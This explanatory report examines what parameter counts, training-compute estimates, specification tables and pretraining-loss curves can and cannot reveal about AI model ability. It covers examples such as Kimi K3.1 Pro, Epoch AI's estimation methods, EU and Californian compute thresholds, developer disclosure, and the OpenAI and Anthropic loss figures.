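Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI suggest how much post-training can improve a model without changing its size. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Both have 2.8 trillion total parameters, about 104 billion of them active. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that K3 scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index and K3.1 Pro scored 55. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms the newer model's score, which placed it fourth of 215 models.

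*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by applying large-scale reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of fields, to K3. Agent Arena uses real users' sessions to estimate how much a model improves on the average one, and its estimate rose from 0.9% for K3 to 5.1% for K3.1 Pro, although a table of sizes would show the two models as identical. The additional training may not explain the whole gain, because Moonshot also replaced some of the layers that relate distant parts of a text to each other, mainly to process long inputs more efficiently.

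### Smaller models that score higher

It is easy to find smaller models that outscore larger ones. Artificial Analysis tested both MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. In an article of 2 December 2026, it reported scores of 11 for the OpenBMB model and 6 for Meta's on its index. The OpenBMB model has 15 billion total parameters, compared with 30 billion for Meta's, and 91% fewer active parameters, at 2.77 billion. Both scores are low compared with the 65 of the best model at the time, and a larger model in the same article, K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, scored 14.

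Among the largest models, too, a smaller model probably outscored a larger one. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot called Kimi K3 the world's largest open-weight AI system when announcing it. Two months later, *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reports, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro became the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, with 46. That was two points above K3's score. Its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had 1.02 trillion parameters, a little over a third of K3's total, so the new model is probably smaller than K3 unless Xiaomi nearly tripled its size between versions. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro then overtook MiMo-V2.6-Pro by nine points, with no more parameters than K3.

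### Sizes within one family

Parameter counts remain useful for comparing models that one developer trained with the same recipe. For example, the three MobileMoE models have 272, 528 and 922 million active parameters, and their average scores are 46.5, 55.4 and 59.8 respectively. Tokenizers, data sources and methods are much less likely to differ within such a family than between companies, so size can explain most of the difference in their scores.

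The same reasoning applies to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. One has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and another has 35 billion, 3 billion of them active. Even without a shared test, a reader could reasonably expect the first to be more capable, because it has more total and active parameters and belongs to the same generation. That expectation would be weaker if the larger model had more experts but no more active parameters or training data, since adding experts in this way eventually hurt mathematics performance in experiments by Nakamura and colleagues. Distilling the smaller model from the larger one could also narrow the gap. Models with similar names do not always share a recipe, as Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro show.

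## What do chip counts and training compute say about a model's ability?

Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, so it seems a better basis for comparison than either alone. Developers of leading models rarely publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the organisation's database of AI models, describes two main methods. One counts the operations that training requires, and the other estimates them from the chips used.

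### Estimating from parameters and tokens

For language models, the number of operations is roughly

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, a model performs about 2 operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 operations per active parameter for each training token. If a developer goes through the data more than once, the operations in every pass count toward training compute.

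DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute. As a check, the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.

The published rows in the invented table fit equally well whether model B is dense or a mixture-of-experts model. If A and B are both dense, A used 5.4 × 10^25 operations and B used 3.2 × 10^26, about six times as many. But if B is a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion active parameters, it used 9.9 × 10^24, less than a fifth of A's total.

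### Estimating from chips

The hardware formula is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose model A's developer ran its 20,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation:

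20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25

This is close to the 5.4 × 10^25 from the parameter formula. For a real model, such agreement would be reassuring because the two calculations use different information.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware estimates usually involve a guess about utilisation. It says 30% to 50% is typical for large training runs, which would put model A's training compute between 4.7 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Some runs have lower utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips, which have slower memory and slower connections than the otherwise similar H100. For reinforcement learning it assumes mostly less than 20%, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently.

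Number format also affects how many operations a chip can perform. Chips can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and they calculate faster with 8. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit ones. If switching to 8 bits sped up model A's training by the same ratio, the same chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Epoch AI counts operations in both formats equally, so a model's total may be larger partly because its developer used less precise arithmetic. When a developer doesn't report the format, the uncertainty can be large. For MedBERT, a small medical model trained for a week on one chip, Epoch AI says the missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

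A 90-day run may include idle days lost to broken machines and restarts. If these add up to 18 days, model A's total training compute falls by a fifth, to 5.0 × 10^25. Assuming 30% utilisation and 18 idle days gives 3.7 × 10^25, while assuming 50% utilisation, 8-bit numbers and no idle days gives 1.2 × 10^26. A reader who knows the number and type of chips and the length of the run may therefore still be unsure of the training compute by a factor of three.

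### Why a cluster's size is not a training run's size

Chip counts in specification tables often cover a company's whole cluster of connected chips. Companies divide these chips among many jobs, including experiments, training several models and serving customers.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million, over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

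A company's total spending is an even weaker clue to one model's training. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Denain and Wu assume prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices and their utilisation rates for pretraining, a run of 10^26 operations on H800s would cost about $120 million to $560 million, or 1% to 6% of that quarter's spending.

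The owner of a cluster does not always use all of it. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents out part of its data-centre capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google, so a count of SpaceX's chips includes some that its competitors use.

### What a compute figure leaves out

Even an exact figure for the final training run covers only part of the computation behind a model. The usual method adds up pretraining and post-training compute and ignores everything else, according to an article by Epoch AI and writers on AI policy at Google DeepMind. This worked reasonably well when pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, because more pretraining compute generally meant a larger model, more data and better results.

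Reinforcement learning has weakened the connection between training compute and ability. The parameter formula leaves out reinforcement learning if the token count covers only pretraining data. Even when a developer includes it, the total counts every operation equally, although some add far more to ability than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond at its high effort setting, against 48% for GPT-4o. The article estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have changed the scores very little. This comparison relies on a guess that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 also used more computation when answering.

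According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search, though it very likely used less training compute. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

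Generating synthetic data takes computation that may not appear in the total reported for the model trained on it. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took the equivalent of about 25% of the computation used in pretraining, an unusually high share. The European Union's AI Act counts this computation, while a US executive order under President Biden did not, so a developer could correctly report two different totals for one model.

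Training compute figures can leave out much more when a model is distilled from another. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with only 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting BERT's own training. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the figures usually leave out that compute too.

Failed runs and experiments are also missing, but leaving them out makes more sense because they help a model only through what the developer learns from them. A competitor can sometimes learn the same lessons at much lower cost from published research or a rival's products.

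### How much better methods are worth

Ho and colleagues estimated how compute and better methods each affect ability, using the scale they built from benchmark scores. They describe a model's ability as

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods, including algorithms and data. Because of the logarithm, tripling compute adds the same amount of ability from any starting point.

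Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the two effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore started with Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, three families of four models each. Meta trained the models within each family with the same recipe, so b should be constant within a family, and the slope of ability against log compute gives k. The average k was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for other models and found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among leading models. They left out distilled models because those models' own compute is too incomplete a measure.

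Better methods have raised b by 0.297 a year, so the training compute needed for a given ability has fallen about sixfold a year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6). By the same formula, a threefold difference in compute changes ability by 0.168 × ln(3), or 0.18 units, less than the 0.30 units from one year of better methods. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 0.16 units between its June and October 2024 versions.

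These results are uncertain because the three families give quite different values of k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain from three times the compute | Yearly gain from better methods (95% interval) | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 times (1 to 10) |
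| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20 times (7 to 50) |

In the central estimate for every family, a year of better methods helps more than tripling compute, but near the lower ends of the first two intervals it does not. Across the full range of estimates, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year by a factor of between 1, meaning no improvement, and 50. Ho and colleagues are most suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is the highest, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

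The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. A yearly average may therefore understate how much new methods help the largest models and overstate how much they help small ones.

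In the invented table, model B's developer used three times as many chips as model A's. If both developers ran their chips equally well for 90 days, B had three times the training compute. With equally good methods, B would then have an expected lead of 0.18 units. If better methods add 0.30 units a year, A's developer could close that gap with methods about seven and a half months more advanced. A specification table might list the release dates but not the quality of the methods.

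### Anthropic's disclosure and outside estimates

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the models' efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

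The limit applies to "most" models, so it does not give a figure for any particular one. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the total includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who makes outside estimates of this kind, replies that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which the parameter formula converts to about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. He also suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, not the 8-bit ones he had assumed, and that utilisation was lower. One wrong assumption can affect several rows of a table, and a table based on his first guess would have had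 the wrong parameter count, the wrong amount of data and four times too much compute. The new figures are also guesses, though they fit the disclosure.

Epoch AI gives its estimates reliability labels, each defined by a 90% interval. The next table shows the interval for each label when the listed value is 10^26 operations. The last column gives the chance that a model listed with three times another's compute actually used more. This assumes that both models have the same label, that the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that nothing else is known about the models.

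| Epoch AI's label | Possible error either way | Range for a listed 10^26 | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 88% |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^25 to 10^27 | 71% |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | 65% |

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is in the lowest category because it relies on second-hand reports about the training. With a k of 0.168, a 31-fold error corresponds to 0.58 units of ability on Ho and colleagues' scale, about the same as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

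If the training compute estimates for every Claude model were too high by the same factor, the order of the models would still be correct. But a comparison with an open-weight model whose developer had published its active parameters and token count would exaggerate Anthropic's advantage in resources.

The newest models often have no estimate of training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, describes a training compute chart from the website Our World in Data that lacks half of the models for this reason, including almost every leading model of the past year. No developer of a leading model on the site's timeline had reported a figure directly. If a table has a number in every cell, readers have reason to wonder where the numbers came from.

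Some compute estimates come from the models' test scores. When Epoch AI knows little about a model's training, it can fit curves relating scores to compute for better-documented models, then find the compute that would normally produce the model's scores. Using such an estimate to predict ability is circular, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these values when they study how compute affects benchmark results. The method can also overestimate the compute of an efficient developer. If a developer's methods are a year ahead of those used to train the models on the curve, its models will appear to have used about six times as much compute as they did. This error may be one reason estimates for Claude models were too high. Epoch AI tries to limit it by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency.

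### Where compute still predicts ability

Training compute is still a good guide to ability when models differ in it by a large factor. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The table below uses their central estimates to show the expected lead of a model with more compute, and how much newer its rival's methods would have to be to cancel that lead.

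| Difference in training compute | Expected lead | Years of better methods needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.18 units | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 0.39 units | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 0.77 units | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1.16 units | 3.9 |

If two models came out in the same year and one used 100 times the training compute of the other, a reader who knows nothing else about them can be fairly confident that the one with more compute is more capable, unless the other is a distilled model. If the difference is only threefold, the reader could easily be wrong.

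A rough calculation shows that compute predicts ability much better among models that span a wide range of compute than among those that span a narrow one. Suppose that differences in method are unrelated to compute and spread models' abilities with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, equal to one year's progress. If models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a millionfold range of compute, compute would explain 83% of the variation in ability. It would explain 36% over a hundredfold range and only 3% over a threefold range.

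The training compute of many leading models falls within a narrow range. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most of the best models released since GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 at its high setting is 0.91 units above GPT-4. Three times the compute would account for only 0.18 of that, so about four fifths of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before answering.

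## Which questions can a specification table answer by itself?

Size and compute are weak evidence of ability among leading models. But a specification table can answer some questions that have little to do with ability, including some from people who plan to run, adapt, pay for or regulate a model. Other entries seem to answer such questions but are of little use without a measurement.

### Memory

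Whether a model will fit on a given machine is mostly arithmetic:

memory for parameters (in bytes) = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 500 GB of memory. One common 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to 531 GB. At 8 bits per parameter, the same model needs 1,000 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, so it can hold the 4-bit version but not the 8-bit one.

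This calculation uses total parameters, even for a mixture-of-experts model. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so the server normally keeps all of them in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the invented model A's 600 billion parameters take 300 GB and fit on the server, while the invented model B's 1.8 trillion take 900 GB and do not.

The server also needs working memory. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 100 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes per number. That comes to 0.41 MB per token, or 41 GB for a document of 100,000 tokens. With 109 GB left over, the server could handle only two such documents at once. Specification tables seldom include the details needed for this calculation, and models differ a lot in how much they store.

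A model that fits may also perform worse than its published scores suggest. Storing parameters with fewer bits can reduce a model's ability, and the developer may have tested a version that uses more bits per parameter than the one that fits.

### Licence

A licence determines whether someone may change a model or sell products built on it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows both. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows commercial use, but any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission. A table that names each licence is therefore more useful than one that just labels both models "open".

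"Open" rarely means that a developer has released everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Users can run and modify such models, but they can't repeat the training or fully check what went into it. Mozilla separately labels models whose developers have promised to release the parameters but haven't yet.

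### Accepted inputs and context window

Readers can use a specification table to rule out models by the inputs they accept. A hospital that wants a model to transcribe recordings can cross off any model that does not take audio. The list of accepted inputs does not show how accurate the remaining models' transcripts will be.

The context window also shows whether a model can process a long document all at once. A 150,000-word English book takes roughly 200,000 tokens, so it is too long for a 128,000-token window. It fits in a million-token window with plenty of room for the model's reasoning and answer, which usually count towards the same limit.

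A model may accept a long text and still use it badly. The simplest test hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. Harder tests require it to follow a chain of references or combine facts from many places. In 2024, researchers at Nvidia published RULER, a set of 13 such tasks, and tried it on 17 models with advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the models could find a single hidden sentence, but almost all got worse as the text grew longer, and only about half still did satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens. Newer models have since replaced those, so the results don't show how well current ones do, but testing at several lengths is still the way to find out how much of a window is useful.

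For example, a specification table would show two models as equal if both list a window of a million tokens. But one might score 90% with 100,000 tokens of text and 85% with 800,000, while the other falls from 92% to 40% over the same range, which would make it a poor choice for long documents.

### Price per token and price per task

Developers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes:

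cost of a task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies between models and has to be measured. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 for a task, while another costs $4 and uses 80,000, with input and output priced the same. The task costs $0.20 with the first model and $0.32 with the second, although the second model's price per token is 60% lower.

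Failed attempts can widen or narrow the cost gap between two models. If the first model succeeds 90% of the time and the second 50%, and the user can spot failures and try again, the average cost per success is $0.22 for the first and $0.64 for the second.

Agents can use far more tokens than the length of their work suggests, because the scaffold typically resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes 2.55 million in total. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, that would cost $20.40. If the developer charged a tenth of that price for repeated text, the cost would fall to $2.76. The discount for repeated text can therefore matter more to a heavy user of agents than the standard input price.

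Comparisons of list prices need the same caution. Mozilla highlights a model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price. That model would be cheaper per task only if it used less than about 3.3 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Even at one list price, Fable 5.2's cost on FrontierCode 2.0 differed more than sixfold between its High and Max settings.

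### Legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the developer's resulting duties: notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

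President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, passed later that year, uses the same number to define a frontier model and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

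*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that the Californian law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

A table that lists accurate training compute can show which side of a threshold a model falls on, but parameter and token counts may not be enough. The invented model B is above both thresholds if it is dense, but just below the European one if it is a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion active parameters. Outside estimates of compute are often too rough to decide such cases.

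Heim and Koessler explain that compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Tests of ability need a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak 16-bit speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more at realistic utilisation.

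### Objections to compute thresholds

The main criticism, from Sara Hooker in 2024, is that compute is a poor measure of risk and that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Regulators can then use ability tests to decide which safety measures a model needs.

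This is a good answer to the complaint about precision, because wrongly including a harmless model means some paperwork and testing for its developer. It is less convincing on obsolescence, because a filter fails if it misses the most capable models. That seems to be happening already, since Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models that advanced the frontier fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in about 15 months.

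On LessWrong, backslashN also sees a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on governments monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Monitoring becomes harder as the cluster needed to train one gets smaller.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. This advice is now outdated, because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning and both the European and Californian rules count the compute it uses.

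Lowering the thresholds would catch more of the efficient models, but also many ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Better training methods, however, are a reason to lower it.

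Lawmakers have other ways to deal with this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. California places some duties on the company, so one model above 10^26 is enough to trigger them. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a state report that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and use.

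### What developers disclose

Regulators may receive figures that the public never sees. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that covers much of a typical specification table: parameters, architecture, accepted inputs, licence, training data, training compute and energy use. Developers who sign the code give some of this information to companies that build on their models. They keep the rest for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. The code encourages developers to publish the information but does not require it. The AI Act does require a public summary of the training content.

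Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour such private disclosure. Ritchie argues that companies could publish their training compute now, because they already have to know it to report to regulators.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is the broadest survey of public disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score in December 2025 was 41, down 17 points in a year, though some of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

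The most relevant result for specification tables is that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for basic information about their models, such as size, components and architecture. Most companies also scored poorly on training data.

A company can release a model's parameters without disclosing much else about it. Companies with open-weight models scored higher on average, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters but can't tell from the file how many tokens the developer trained it on.

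The index scored models that have since been replaced, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and some companies may disclose more now. Anthropic, for example, has begun to publish how it divides its computing power among uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That helps outsiders follow the company's priorities, but it does not fill in the compute row for a particular model.

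### Labelling each entry

Because disclosed numbers and guesses look alike in a table, each entry needs a label. Our World in Data's chart of training compute uses blue dots for figures from developers and brown dots for Epoch AI's estimates (Bachler, 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency*). A specification table can do the same in words, with "disclosed" for a developer's own figure, "estimated" for a calculation with a stated method, and "rumoured" for an unconfirmed second-hand report.

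| Entry | Value | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, total parameters | 116.8 billion | Disclosed | OpenAI; anyone can check it against the released file |
| Most Claude models of 2026, training compute | Under 10^26 operations | Disclosed | Kaplan, December 2026; an upper limit, not a figure for any one model |
| Claude Opus 4 models, active parameters | About 450 billion | Estimated | Vladimir Nesov, December 2026; depends on several guesses, and his earlier figure was 650 billion |
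| GPT-4, training compute | About 2 × 10^25 operations | Rumoured | Epoch AI's calculation from second-hand reports; could be 31 times too high or too low |
| Claude Fable 5.2, total parameters | Unknown | Not disclosed | No figure from Anthropic |

The GPT-4 entry is a calculation, but it gets the weaker label because its inputs are rumours. The same rule applies whenever someone multiplies a disclosed token count by a rumoured parameter count. The date matters because estimates change. The basis column lets a reader notice when several entries depend on one guess, since ten news articles that repeat the same leak count as one source.

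## Can pretraining loss serve as a common measure across laboratories?

Laboratories rarely publish the pretraining loss of their models, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI released a series of pretraining losses for its own models, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. Unlike a parameter count or a compute total, loss measures how well a model performs, and a developer can calculate it for any language model. It could therefore substitute for a shared benchmark if different laboratories' losses measure the same thing.

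### How to calculate loss

The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

T is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 25% adds 1.39 to the sum, 90% adds 0.11, and 100% adds nothing. These values are in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

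The formula averages over tokens, so the result depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose models P and Q predict the same 1,000 bytes of text, about 1,000 characters of plain English.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Loss for the whole text | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Q has the worse loss per token but predicts the text better overall. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to guess, but there are fewer of them. The last row removes the effect of the tokenizer:

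bits per byte = (tokens × loss per token) / (bytes × ln 2)

This figure also measures compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The 1,000 bytes shrink to about 90 with P's predictions and about 87 with Q's. These sizes exclude the model itself, which the program also needs to unpack the file.

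Bits per byte still depends on the text. Computer code has more easily predicted elements, such as closing brackets and repeated names, than a novel does. A model's loss also falls when the model can see more of the preceding text. Two laboratories can therefore report different losses for equally good models because they chose different documents or context lengths.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

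In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. The main figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). GPT-3.5 therefore gave the correct next token a probability of 37% on average (a geometric mean), GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model at 0.8 gives it 45%. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code.

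Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process: training a predictor (or, equivalently, a compressor) on a very large body of text. If that is right, the quality of the predictor is the most important thing to track. OpenAI also links abilities to particular losses. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

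Loss also has practical advantages over benchmark scores. Testers need no scaffold or rule about answer formats, and a model is very unlikely to reach a perfect score. According to OpenAI, a model's chain of reasoning does not lower its perplexity, so effort settings do not affect loss. Loss also reflects improvements in data and pretraining methods, which compute figures leave out. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a comment making this point from Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluator METR and was speaking personally. Tenobrus considers perplexity a much better basis for slowing AI development than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

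Pachocki's main purpose was to slow development. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross one until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher score than Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability.

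### What a reader can compare between the two curves

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so a reader cannot tell from the heights of the two curves whose models predict better. Even converting OpenAI's figures to bits per byte requires knowing the average length of a token in OpenAI's code. A loss of 0.76 is 0.27 bits per byte if the average token is four bytes long, and 0.37 if it is three.

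oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Strictly, even a slope has a unit, since a fall of 0.1 nats per token means more on one text than on another. The ratio of a laboratory's later slope to its earlier one is safer, because the units cancel.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated such a ratio for METR by fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

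Now suppose that someone measures the same models on another text with another tokenizer, and that every new loss equals 0.1 plus 1.4 times the old one. (This conversion is invented.)

| | OpenAI's figures | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 0.91 | 1.37 |
| Yearly fall before February 2026 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Yearly fall since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.218 |
| Later fall divided by earlier fall | 7.1 | 7.1 |

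The height and both slopes change, but the ratio of the slopes, the order of the models and the date of the bend stay the same. A change of unit doesn't affect percentage falls, but the added 0.1 does. If losses on the two texts are not linearly related, the ratio stays only approximately the same.

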